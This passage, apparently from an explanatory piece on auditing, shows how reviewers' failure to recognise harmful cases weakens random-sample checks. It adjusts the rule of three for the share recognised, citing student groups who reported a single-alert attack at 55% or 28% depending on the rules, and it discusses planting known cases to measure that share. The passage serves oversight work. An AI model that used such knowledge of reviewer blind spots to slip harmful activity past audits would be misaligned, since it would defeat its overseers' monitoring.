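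Reviewers' mistakes weaken every method that relies on their judgement. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the harmful cases they see, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). Under the quieter rules, 55% of student groups reported the single-alert attack. If reviewers recognised the same share of harmful cases, 3,000 clean checks would give an upper limit of about 1,800 harmful events a day instead of 1,000. At the 28% reported under the default rules, the limit would be about 3,600.

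An auditor can estimate s by hiding known harmful cases in the sample. Having two people review each case separately may also help, but it doubles the cost and still misses harm that neither recognises. If reviewers can't recognise even the planted cases of some kind of harm, more random checks are a waste of money. The operator would do better to collect records that would make the harm visible, or to limit how much of that activity anyone can carry out.
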